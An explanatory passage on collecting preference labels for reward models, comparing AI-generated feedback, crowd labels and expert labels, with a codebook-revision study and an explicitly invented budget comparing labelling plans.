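A cheaper alternative is AI feedback, in which a model gives the preference labels. Two datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 in place of human labellers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* raises three objections: the labels can only be as good as GPT-4's judgement, GPT-4 tends to prefer responses that resemble its own, and OpenAI's terms restrict commercial use of the data.

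A model can outperform the teacher model that supplied its training data if the teacher's mistakes are scattered enough to cancel out in training. In the results accompanying *HelpSteer2*, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained partly on data from GPT-4 scored 90.8% on RewardBench, while the versions of GPT-4 in the same comparison scored about 85–86%. But RewardBench may overstate the accuracy of models trained on GPT-4 data, because GPT-4 supplied some of its gold labels.

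Other early evidence was worse for AI feedback. Wang and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2024), who found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback did little better than guessing on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. The same was true after training on Anthropic's crowd labels, so replacing crowd labels with GPT-4's did not solve the problem. The order of the responses can also sway AI judges. Nvidia's human labellers chose the second response only about five percentage points more often than the first, while Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude. A developer can reduce this bias by asking the judge twice with the order reversed, as Tan and colleagues did, and discarding inconsistent answers.

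These results concern models from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable judges. But a developer that relies on labels from current models still has to find the errors in them. If the same AI judge supplies both the training labels and the evaluation, the trained model will score well for repeating the judge's mistakes.

### Where expert time goes furthest

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025, directly or through suppliers, even though they had the strongest models. The paper takes this as a sign that labels from human specialists remain valuable. It is weak evidence about preference labels in particular, because developers also hire specialists for other work. OpenAI used physicians to write HealthBench's rubrics and experienced professionals to write GDPval's tasks, and experts can also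 check AI feedback.

Developers can reuse much of this other work. A preference label covers one pair, while one rubric can be used to score every response to a prompt. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour, takes 12 minutes to compare two responses and takes half an hour to write a rubric. A label then costs $20 and a rubric $50. If applying the rubric costs almost nothing, the rubric becomes cheaper than labels at the third pair for that prompt. RLHF can generate many more responses than that, but the rubric saves money only if it covers the errors in those responses.

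He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, looked for the cases where an expert's explanation would be most useful. Two experts had spent six months writing and revising a codebook, a set of rules for classifying what people say in tutoring sessions. He and colleagues took the earliest version and had six language models apply it to 6,595 remarks. They measured disagreement about each remark as:

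D = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(6)

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label. D is 0 if all six models agree, 0.25 if five agree and one differs, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if they all choose different labels.

Experts then labelled some of the remarks with high disagreement and explained their reasoning, and a language model used the explanations to revise the codebook. On a separate test set, language models using the revised codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% using the original, which had taken six months. The revision needed only a few extra hours of expert time. Two automatic methods that revised the codebook without expert input did worse than the original.

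The project classified remarks rather than collecting preference labels, and 64.9% still leaves many errors. The rules were also meant for language models, so people might have done better with the experts' version. But the result suggests developers should ask experts to explain hard cases as well as decide them, since an explanation can improve thousands of later labels.

### How to spend $60,000

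An invented budget shows how these choices compare. The hourly rates are assumptions, not market prices:

- A crowd worker earns $20 an hour and takes six minutes per pair, so a label costs $2.
- An expert earns $100 an hour and takes 12 minutes, so a label costs $20.
- In 80% of pairs, a crowd worker is right 70% of the time and an expert 95%.
- The other 20% are specialised questions with a persuasive wrong answer. A crowd worker is right 35% of the time and an expert 85%.
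- Labellers err independently within each group of pairs.

| Plan | Pairs labelled | Labels correct overall | Correct on persuasive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd label per pair | 30,000 | 63% | 35% |
| Majority of three crowd labels | 10,000 | 68% | 28% |
| One expert label per pair | 3,000 | 93% | 85% |
| Two crowd labels, with an expert deciding when they differ | about 4,800 | 81% | 51% |
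| An expert for specialised questions, three crowd labels for the rest | about 6,800 | 80% | 85% |

Sending only disputed pairs to an expert raises overall accuracy from 63% to 81%. But the two crowd workers agree on the wrong answer in 42% of the persuasive pairs, and the expert never sees those. The final labels on persuasive pairs are therefore close to an even split between right and wrong, so a reward model would learn almost nothing from them about which answer to prefer.

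Sending questions to experts by subject gives nearly the same overall accuracy, covers more pairs, and has experts judge all the persuasive ones. But the developer has to recognise a specialised question from the prompt. A question about honey for a baby's cough, for example, might look like a cooking or parenting question. If the developer spots only half of the specialised questions, accuracy on the persuasive pairs falls from 85% to about 57%.

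A developer can combine the two approaches by sending experts the medical, legal and similar prompts, along with any other pairs on which the crowd disagreed. It should also have experts check a random sample of the pairs on which the crowd agreed. Checking 300 of these would cost $6,000, a tenth of the budget. If 60 of the 300 crowd labels were wrong, the developer could estimate that roughly 15% to 25% of all unanimous labels were wrong, and could look for the subjects with the most errors.

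Higher expert pay reduces the number of pairs the developer can afford to label, but it doesn't change which plan gives accurate labels on the persuasive ones. At $250 an hour, the rate Yasunaga and colleagues paid, an expert label in this example would cost $50. The budget would then cover 1,200 pairs with experts alone, or about 4,050 if experts judged only the specialised questions. The crowd would still mislabel most of the persuasive pairs, however many labels the developer bought.

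The prices also leave out quality control. If a project discards half its labels, as HelpSteer2 did, each crowd label it keeps costs $4, not counting reviewers' pay. Expert labels need checking too, since experts also disagree.
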